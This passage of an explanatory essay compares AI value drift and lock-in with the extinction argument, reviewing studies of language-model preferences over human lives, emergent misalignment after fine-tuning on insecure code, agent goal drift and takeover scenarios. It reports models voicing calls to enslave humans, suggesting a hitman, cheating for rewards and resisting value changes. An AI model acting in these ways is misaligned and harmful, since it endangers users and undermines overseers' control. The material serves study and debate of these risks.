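| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A large enough lead would outweigh any advantage an invention gave to opponents |
| Rebellion | Coups often succeed because soldiers join in or stand aside | Loyal machines could replace the soldiers |

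The regime would also have to preserve its values accurately. Written laws don't do this well, since later readers have to guess how the founders would have dealt with new situations. An AI that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions for as long as it existed. Computers can store many copies of it and repair damaged ones by comparing them with the others.

Having several copies of the AI vote could guard against random drift. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of departing from the founders' values on some question, independently of the others. If five copies vote, the chance that most of them depart is about one in 100,000. The regime could also run an untouched copy of the original AI to decide anything important. Neither method would correct a mistake in the original. For example, if the founders trained the care home AI to prefer quiet, all five copies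 would vote for sedatives.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that lasting lock-in is feasible, but not that it is likely. They are fairly confident that it could last millions of years on Earth, because a regime could forbid progress, including progress in philosophy. Lasting trillions of years would mean leaving Earth and perhaps meeting aliens.

They are less certain that AI systems would stay loyal, because developers would have to solve alignment first. Lock-in therefore becomes easier as AI gets better at doing what its makers want, and the progress that would prevent the tomato agent's trick could also help a dictator. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, lists successful alignment to bad values as one way AI could bring about a totalitarian regime.

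Lock-in might happen without a dictator. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify it as a systemic risk, meaning one that can arise from the way AI fits into society without any single system misbehaving. Finnveden and colleagues describe how it could happen gradually. A government that only wanted a few calm decades might build very stable institutions, and its successors might find it easy to extend them, so there might be no particular day on which lock-in happened.

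Some stability would be welcome, since most people want a ban on slavery to last. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. For this to work, the AI systems protecting the institution would have to accept a vote against the values they were protecting. They would also have to leave voters free to form their own views, which would be hard to guarantee if the same systems wrote most of what people read.

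## Do today's models show distorted or drifting values?

Researchers can test whether today's language models have distorted values. They usually ask a model to choose between outcomes, or train it on a narrow task and look at what else changes.

### The price of a life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a model could answer only "A" or "B". In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues say they asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

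They then gave every outcome a score, called its utility. Models don't always give the same answer, so the method treats each score as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.6, while y has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.8. The averages differ by 1, and the square root, √(0.6² + 0.8²), is also 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose x 84 percent of the time. A computer adjusts all the scores until these predictions fit the model's real choices as closely as possible.

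The scores correctly predicted 92.0 percent of the GPT-4o choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. The largest models showed circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, less than 1 percent of the time.

To compare human lives, the researchers varied how many people an outcome saved and where they came from. They fitted a curve for each country:

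U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra life adds less than the one before. The number b is the score for one life, and a sets how fast the score rises.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 0 for Japan and −1.15 for the United States. One Japanese life scores 0. N American lives have the same score when 0.5 × ln(N) − 1.15 = 0, so ln(N) is 2.3 and N is about 10.

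Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny these preferences if asked directly.

The logarithm can turn a fairly small difference in scores into a shocking rate. This table keeps *a* at 0.5 and uses the spreads from the earlier example.

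| Gap in score between one Japanese and one American life | Chance of choosing the Japanese life, one against one | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.29 | 61% | 1.8 |
| 0.58 | 72% | 3.2 |
| 1.15 | 87% | 10 |

The rate also depends on a, which measures how strongly the number of people saved affects the model's preferences. If a were 0.25, a gap of 0.58 would already produce a rate of about ten. A model with only a slight preference for saving a hundred people over saving one will therefore appear to value some nationalities far less than others, even if its preference between them is mild.

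### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors and relabelled the options. The scores stayed much the same, so they are unlikely to be just noise. But a model's scores across hundreds of outcomes can stay very similar overall even if the gap between two nationalities halves, which would change the rate in the table from ten lives to about three.

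Changing the wording can have a similar effect. The original question asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, which sounds more like choosing between two pieces of news than deciding whom to rescue. When one critic explicitly stated that saving one group meant the other would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7.

The order of the options matters most when a model has no strong preference. In those cases, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" whatever it stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the scores fit better. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it also shows that the researchers should have included a "no preference" option.

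Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then through 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons. Researchers who gave GPT-4o a neutral option when asking it to compare lives found that it consistently treated nationalities as equal.

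The available answers also affected how closely a model's abstract ranking of values matched its choices in dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could stay neutral in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could stay neutral in both, it fell to around zero or below for many of them. Those models gave so few decisive answers that there was little to rank, so the low correlations don't prove that they have no values. "It depends" is also often the right answer to whether truth matters more than privacy.

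A forced choice can therefore create a preference or greatly exaggerate one. But some real choices are forced. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it can't answer "depends". If it let a program with the slight bias in the table's second row decide, the Japanese patient would get the ventilator 61 times in 100.

A model may also have more than one ranking of its preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that models' choices can be circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and can change with the order and wording of the question. It examines whether one model's repeated choices reflect a mix of rankings. If they do, averaging those choices could produce a ranking that the model doesn't follow in any single conversation.

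### Would a model work for what it prefers?

People usually try harder to win a prize they badly want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this is true of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the paired choices and again found coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4 percent of held-back choices.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking for half the entries and from the bottom third for the rest. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt.

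| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Favoured outcome against disfavoured outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to work hard against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models' preferences made no reliable difference to the quality of their work across 8,400 comparisons. The other rows rule out the simplest explanations, that the models couldn't improve their work or that the judges couldn't tell when they had. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which Zhou and Ackerman chose because developers had probably trained models to avoid them.

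This is good evidence against treating the rankings as goals that models pursue. It is weaker evidence against biased decisions, because a model can favour one group without pursuing a goal. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-scoring outcome in more than 60 percent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals. A distorted ranking is therefore most worrying when a model's job is to make choices, such as ordering a hospital queue.

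### Trolleys and nuclear crises

Moral dilemmas test for cold calculation more directly. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers who compare models with people on such dilemmas have found that larger models tend to answer more like people, although newer versions don't always. They have also found that many models rely too heavily on particular principles. GPT-4o almost always gives the utilitarian answer when asked whether an act is "morally permissible", but not when asked "Should I?".

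The researchers' choice of people for comparison also matters. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions behind studies that match models to human cultures: that the measured values belong to the model rather than the test, that agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a given culture. It found significant limitations in this kind of survey. For example, a model that agrees with most people about trolley problems might still disagree with them about euthanasia.

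In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne studied much larger decisions by putting leading models in simulated nuclear crises and observing what they chose. Earlier writers could mostly only theorise about how machines would reason in such crises. Payne had argued in 2021 that AI lacks the bodily and emotional basis of human strategic judgment, which can restrain leaders or mislead them.

The study's subtitle refers to the models' "sophisticated reasoning", but a model could reason well about deterrence while giving no weight to the people living in the target cities. A simulation can show which arguments a model considers, but it is a poor guide to what the model would do with real missiles, because the model may just be playing a part, as in the contrived tests of scheming.

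Governments might give AI a role in such decisions even if its judgment were no better than theirs. The study mentions experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government could then have a reason to give up control, and the model's values would matter much more.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

The tests described so far used models as their developers released them. But companies often *fine-tune* models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe how this can change much more about a model than the job requires. They call the effect *emergent misalignment* and first reported it in February 2025.

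"Emergent Misalignment" describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to say that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who said she was fed up with her husband.

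On eight open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. Another AI model judged how harmful the answers were.

Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training a model to obey harmful requests. Training on the same flawed answers also didn't produce similar misalignment when the user in each example asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intentions matter, since secretly giving a beginner dangerous code looks malicious in a way that supplying it for a lesson doesn't.

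Fine-tuning on number sequences can also make a model give misaligned answers. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. Its continuations often included numbers such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction, and it gave misaligned answers, especially when questions had the same format as the training examples.

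These percentages don't measure how often a fine-tuned model would misbehave in ordinary use, since they come from a few selected questions. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm. But the effect has replicated well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four.

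Another replication suggests that ordinary tests can miss the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. Both models seemed fine in the standard test, but the misaligned answers came back when the researchers added instructions about coding. These answers were more common when the mixture had contained more insecure code. A developer who mixed in good examples, which earlier work had suggested was a promising remedy, might only have hidden the problem from the test.

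### The villain in the training data

Most explanations start from the fact that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features researchers can try to interpret. The feature that pushed the model most strongly towards misalignment, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

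Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature could make a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

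This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the feature. It fits *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which argues that the model already has a malicious character learned from the text it was trained on, and that fine-tuning on bad examples makes it more active.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports an argument by Soligo and colleagues for why the model becomes broadly malicious instead of just learning to write bad code. They argue that the training process finds the broad change more easily because a general shift towards malice accounts for all 6,000 examples. To learn malice only in programming, the model would also have to learn not to apply it elsewhere.

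The spread may be less mysterious than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether it is really "emergent", since the original model may already represent the training examples and the later questions as similar. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict where it will appear. If that holds up, developers might be able to spot some of the danger before they fine-tune a model.

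Katja Grace's point about learning values from many examples is compatible with emergent misalignment, since the model may still know what kindness is. Emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of further training can change which of its learned characters the model plays when it answers the user. The model then says villainous things, but there is no sign that it is planning harm. Betley and colleagues describe this behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so it looks little like a paperclip maximiser.

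Developers could also cause emergent misalignment without training on any obviously malicious examples. *Knowingly Wrong* cites research that found it in models that had learned to cheat for rewards, including in a company's real training runs. OpenAI sometimes accidentally rewarded cheating before the attack on Hugging Face, though that doesn't prove emergent misalignment caused the attack.

### Drift during a long job

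Fine-tuning changes a model's internal numbers, but an agent can also drift from its goal during a single task. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, tests this with simulated stock trading. The agent's instructions give it one goal, and it encounters a competing one as it works. If it were told to support clean energy, for example, buying shares in an oil company or holding cash it should be investing would count as drift through *action*.

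In some versions, the agent first has to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. In the study, keeping shares bought for the temporary goal counts as drift through *inaction*, which someone who checked only the agent's new purchases would miss.

Neither measure shows whether the agent's values have changed or it has lost track of its instructions. Today's models usually keep the same weights (the numbers set by training) throughout a task, and only the text they are working from changes. Restarting the agent without the earlier text should therefore remove this kind of drift, unless the agent has passed on its new aims in its notes. The care home AI in the previous section was a harder case because it kept revising its own values.

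Mazeika and colleagues found little drift when they placed choices between pairs of outcomes within long software-engineering records. GPT-4o-mini's scores for seven outcomes barely changed over ten stages. But the records described someone else's technical problem and gave the model no reason to change its preferences. A much better test would measure the values of an agent that had spent months trying to please impatient customers.

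### How far the evidence reaches

Current models can have unintended preferences that are consistent enough to predict, at least when the questions are asked in the same way. It is also well established that narrow training can damage a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the training. Both problems already matter because companies fine-tune models and use them to make decisions about people.

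It is an extrapolation to say that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. It is a larger extrapolation to say that a model has a single set of values it would pursue in every setting, or that a more capable successor would impose those values on the world. The experiments with rewording, neutral answers and prizes all count against the idea that existing models have values this consistent.

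Some of the scores look like early signs of the dangers that Bostrom and others predicted. Larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which resembles goal preservation. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show models resisting such changes. They also retrained a small Llama model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly on 90.6 percent of choices, up from 73.2 percent. Larger models also tended to give lower scores to outcomes in which they gained power by force. If the scores on changed preferences are a warning about what a future AI would do, these scores should count as some reassurance.

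## How do the extinction argument and the value-drift concern differ?

An AI that values some human lives more than others could make a hospital queue unfair without threatening humanity's survival. The extinction argument assumes a far more capable system with far worse values, while value drift can begin with models that companies already sell.

| | Extinction argument | Value-drift concern |
|---|---|---|
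| Premises needed | AI takes control or people lose it, nobody stops what follows, and the AI has a reason to kill everyone or too little reason not to | People rely on AI for important decisions, its values differ from theirs, and nobody corrects it |
| Capability assumed | Enough to defeat humanity or manage without it | Enough for people to trust it with a job |
| Degree of misalignment | Extreme | Anything from slight to extreme |
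| Speed | Usually sudden, sometimes slow | Usually slow, sometimes sudden |
| Reversibility | None | Reversible until people lose the power to change course |
| Present evidence | Indirect: agents that break rules to gain access | Direct but small-scale: distorted preferences, and broad damage from narrow training |
| Warning signs | AI that evades oversight, hides its abilities or can maintain its own machines | Decisions that nobody can explain, appeal against or undo |
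| Main remedies | Not building such a system, containing it, keeping the ability to shut it down | Audits, appeals and regular revision of the AI's objectives |

### What each worry assumes

Carlsmith's six premises support only the conclusion that AI would disempower humanity, so the extinction argument also has to show that everyone would die. Value drift requires fewer steps, some of which have already happened.

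This comparison makes the value-drift concern look stronger than it is, because the term covers everything from a biased benefits program to a world order that nobody can ever change. Researchers have good evidence for the small cases. But a permanent bad order would require AI powerful enough to defeat every attempt to correct it, and the evidence for that is about as indirect as the evidence for extinction.

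Speed doesn't cleanly separate the two worries either. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a sudden nuclear war could leave survivors at bare subsistence, while AI systems might gather power slowly before killing everyone.

Slow dangers are harder to act on. If each year of AI development raised the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, no single year would look alarming, but twenty years would add ten points. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that this makes it hard to apply the precautionary principle, which tells governments to avoid policies with a serious chance of very great harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is a political problem, but reply that in principle governments should also count how each year's development makes the next harder to stop. They add that the total risk must cross the acceptable limit at some point, even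 if nobody can tell when.

With a sudden takeover, people may have to act before they have clear evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss the hopeful view that humanity will reach several checkpoints, such as deciding whether to build a superintelligence, automate the whole economy or give AI control of weapons. They think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are much less promising, because it could manipulate people or find its own resources. Value drift offers more chances to intervene, but people may pass up each one because it seems to matter so little.

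### From green tea to catastrophe

How bad do an AI's values have to be? Thorstad gives the example of a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, but this is no reason to expect it to take over the world. He describes two much worse kinds of misalignment that could support the argument about power-seeking:

- *Catastrophic underweighting*: the AI gives some kinds of human disempowerment far less negative weight than it should.
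- *Rapid swamping*: the AI values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs human disempowerment.

Suppose an AI should count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points. Underweighting occurs if it counts a loss of only ten, because it will then disempower everyone for a gain of eleven. In swamping, the AI counts the full million but also gains a point for every paperclip, so it will disempower everyone for a million and one paperclips.

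A small error can also lead to swamping if it adds up without limit. Suppose the tea-loving AI gains a hundredth of a point for each extra cup. One extra cup a day for each of 8.3 billion people would give it 83 million points a day, so it would disempower humanity to make everyone drink tea. If it could never gain more than a hundred points in total from tea, it wouldn't. The risk therefore depends on whether an AI's values have a ceiling as well as how far each one is from ours.

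Thorstad finds no example of a wrongly learned goal that approaches the degree of misalignment the argument requires. Both of his categories concern disempowerment, and an AI could care very little whether people kept control of their future but still care a great deal whether they survived. To cause extinction, it would also have to underweight human survival, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Value drift requires much less misalignment, and the damage depends on where the AI works.

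### One error in three settings

Suppose an AI judges a year of someone's life by adding up the good in it and subtracting the pain, which it counts double. In this invented example, an ordinary year contains 10 points of good and 4 of pain, and a year with a painful illness contains 8 of good and 5 of pain. The last column shows a machine mind that enjoys life and never feels pain.

| Weight given to pain | Year with a painful illness | Ordinary year | Year of a painless machine mind |
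|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +3 | +6 | +10 |
| Double | −2 | +2 | +10 |
| Triple | −7 | −2 | +10 |

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's AI adviser recommends ending treatment for a woman with a painful illness because it scores her coming year at −2. Her doctor asks her, learns that she wants to carry on, and ignores the advice. Some tired doctors will follow similar advice without asking, so patients may still die because of the error. But the hospital can compare the recommendations with patients' wishes and find the pattern of errors.

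In a national version of this example, the same AI decides which treatments a country's health service pays for. It cuts funding for people with painful illnesses, and many of them die early. Average pain falls, so the official figures look good. After some years, patients' groups work out what is happening and parliament corrects the weights, but the deaths can't be undone. This is severe value drift, though the AI never sought power and humanity was never at risk of extinction.

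If nobody can overrule the AI but it only decides who gets treatment, it still keeps healthy people alive, because it scores their lives at +2. If it looks for the best possible use of the world's resources, it will find that painless machine minds score +10, and it may replace everyone with them. Correcting the original error wouldn't help, because an ordinary human year would then score +6, still below +10. The AI gives no weight to the fact that the people it would replace are already alive and want to go on living.

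An AI that counted pain triple would prefer an empty world to one full of ordinary people, even without machine minds to replace them. Carlsmith points to a similar disagreement between classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering. The two groups have a lot in common, but if each pursued its aim without limit, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians would empty it of life.

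### When value drift becomes extinction

Value drift is most likely to end in extinction if an AI has unchecked power, optimises hard and gives human survival no protected weight.

*Unchecked power* means that nobody can stop or correct the AI. People have never had identical values, and Carlsmith notes that they live together partly because laws, rivals and other checks stop anyone from imposing a personal ideal on everyone else. He suggests that alignment may therefore be as much about the balance of power as about values. Countries with conflicting goals usually avoid destroying each other, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence works only if each side can hurt the other, and we might be unable to hurt a superintelligence.

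*Hard optimisation* means searching for the highest possible score instead of stopping at one that is good enough. A health service that aimed to cut severe pain by a fifth would have no reason to consider replacing its patients. If companies that ignored people's needs kept displacing those that didn't, competition could have a similar effect to hard optimisation without any single AI optimising that hard.

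*Protected weight* means the AI won't trade human survival for anything, however many points it would gain. This rule could prevent extinction but still allow a terrible future. For example, an AI that counted pain double might keep everyone alive under permanent sedation.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI would keep humanity in misery for long. They ask why an AI that had reduced people to subsistence because of competition for resources wouldn't then let them die. There may be no good answer if the AI gave human survival no weight, but an AI that protected survival and little else would have a reason to stop at subsistence.

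Even with all three conditions, extinction isn't certain, because the AI's goal might require living people, as the tea-loving AI's does.

### Are we just afraid of our descendants?

Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI are mostly afraid of something that would happen anyway. In his blog post *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he argues that human cultures are very flexible and have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present pace, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. People could then live alongside younger generations who were more powerful and had very different values.

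Hanson compares this with the standard story in which one AI rapidly improves itself and takes over. In that story, the successors are machines, they arrive sooner, and a single ruler is less likely to respect the property of people who have become obsolete. He doubts that it matters much whether the successors are made of metal, and he finds the speed implausible. In a world with many powers, older minds might retire and live off their investments, though he says this is far from guaranteed. In a later essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

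One reader replied to the blog post that "all humans die" seems an important difference between the two futures. Every generation dies, but its children normally outlive it. Hanson's argument therefore explains worries about value drift much better than worries about extinction. He answers that people who fear AI more than human descendants must believe those descendants are much less likely to kill earlier generations, and asks how sure they are of that.

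Carlsmith finds this part of Hanson's case under-argued. Hanson expects AI systems to resemble us because developers will design them to fill human roles, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people. But a system can do a human job without having human values, and laws may not protect people if AI holds most of the physical power. It is also sometimes reasonable to fear someone who is different, for example if the difference is that he likes murder.

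Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about human change more seriously. Our values have shifted through competition and accident as well as careful thought. If that continues, even without AI, our descendants could eventually create a world we would find worthless.

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because almost any beings, even ones who loved causing suffering, would be glad that nobody had prevented them from having their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad they hadn't forced their values on us, if they understood everything we now know. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, could come to see that he was wrong. In that case, a Greek who had locked in slavery would have made a mistake by his own standards.

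But Hanson doesn't think reason has played much part in moral change. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after careful reflection, and we might be just as horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith observes that this is a strange reason to leave the future alone, since it suggests we should try to influence it more. He still shares Hanson's discomfort with trying to control what future people value.

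Newcomers aren't dangerous just because their values differ from ours. A commenter on one of Carlsmith's essays points out that every growing population adds people whose values differ from ours and reduces our share of power, yet few of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Newcomers are much more dangerous if they don't need us and nobody can restrain them.

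### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also complain that extinction gets too much attention. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how to assess risks in public debate, disagrees with a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Swoboda and colleagues set out the critics' argument that talk of extinction encourages investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist. According to this argument, these effects draw attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation.

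Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains that better than fear does. California's governor signed bills on faked images and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. The researchers accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, could reduce present harms without doing much about a hostile superintelligence. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and they give few political examples. California's legislature also had to spend time on the vetoed bill.

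Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on one possible future leaves less for other things. They reviewed 81 academic papers about AI escaping human control and found that almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions such an escape would depend on. This is a fair criticism of the papers, but the review doesn't measure how much attention extinction has taken from other problems. Two of the neglected problems they mention, the growing power of technology companies and society's dependence on their infrastructure, could also contribute to lasting value drift.

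*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test of distraction. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

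The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones.

The second experiment gave a hint of distraction: after reading about extinction, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. So the evidence is fairly good that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from bias or job losses.

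The experiments had people read five headlines, which is very different from hearing about extinction for years. They also couldn't measure what editors publish, what foundations fund or what lawmakers work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about institutions and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Because the experiments compared extinction with immediate harms, we don't know whether talk of extinction reduces concern about slower dangers, such as value lock-in.

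Talk of extinction may also hold people's attention less than its critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it hasn't mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, but before the alarm of autumn 2026.

Experts' concerns are also spread widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Only 26.8 percent of lists included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Centralisation of power was on 23.5 percent, and disinformation on 22.1 percent.

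### Which remedies help with both?

Keeping the power to overrule an AI helps with both worries. It lets a doctor reject bad advice, a parliament change a formula and an engineer shut down a system that has started to resist. To use that power, people need to know what the system is doing and be able to manage without it for a while. Outside inspections, limits on what any one system controls and tests of how systems behave under pressure also help with both.

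Other measures mostly help with only one of the two problems. Vaccines, secure laboratories and isolated shelters could make extinction less likely, but they wouldn't correct a health service that undervalued the sick. A right to appeal to a human official would help that service's patients, but it wouldn't stop a machine that had already taken control.

Some remedies reduce one danger and increase the other. Cappelen and colleagues compare a world with one superintelligence to a world with many. Suppose, for illustration, that each superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of sharing our values. With only one, humanity has a 30 percent chance of survival. With many, about 30 percent would share our values, and if they all bargained peacefully, those AIs might secure 30 percent of the world's resources. People would then survive, but AIs with other values would control the remaining 70 percent.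 The bargain could fail if the AIs fought, if the hostile ones could easily kill us anyway, or if making an AI share our values left it weaker than its rivals.

Better regulation and more careful engineering would help with both worries. Swoboda and colleagues consider the argument that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or short-sighted, so we should work on those failings and devote few resources to scenarios about superintelligence. But people may need to study those scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most, and with a superintelligence they might not get a second chance.

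A permanent rule that no AI may trade away human survival would address the extinction argument most directly, but it would also be a small case of value lock-in. Few people would object to that, but someone would have to define human survival. A strict definition might forbid people to move their minds into machines, as Moravec hoped they would, while a loose one might allow an AI to replace everyone with copies.

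## Would extinction be worse than survival under the wrong values?

A rule that puts human survival above everything else makes sense only if extinction is worse than anything that could happen to the survivors. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, largely because they disagree about what would make extinction bad.

### Peace, 99 percent and 100 percent

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

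His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would fit into half a second. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and humanity could still have most of that history, but the second war would leave no survivors.

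Classical utilitarians would agree with Parfit because nearly all possible happiness lies in the future. People who think the sum of happiness matters little, and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would agree too, because the highest achievements in these areas would probably come in later centuries.

Parfit was right about public opinion. The Psychologist reports a study in which researchers asked 1,251 Britons versions of his question. One group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of people, and one that killed everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. Their answer makes sense if they were counting deaths. In Parfit's version, going from peace to the first war adds 99 times as many deaths as going from the first war to the second.

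### People who never exist

Counting only the deaths fits a *person-affecting view*, which holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses a third child whom she could have had but didn't. It's hard to see whom she wronged, because there was never a child to miss out on anything. If the same is true of all the generations that extinction would prevent, then losing Parfit's billion years harms none of the people who would have lived in them.

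Extinction by AI would still be terrible on this view. More than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and many would die in pain and terror. If they saw it coming, they would also know that no one would come after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that this knowledge would leave many people despondent and detached from much of what gives their lives value. For example, a researcher whose cure was fifty years away might see no point in working on it.

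But a gentle extinction might not be bad. Suppose an AI persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, and the last person died in comfort 120 years later. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction wouldn't be wrong if it harmed no one alive against their will. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes.

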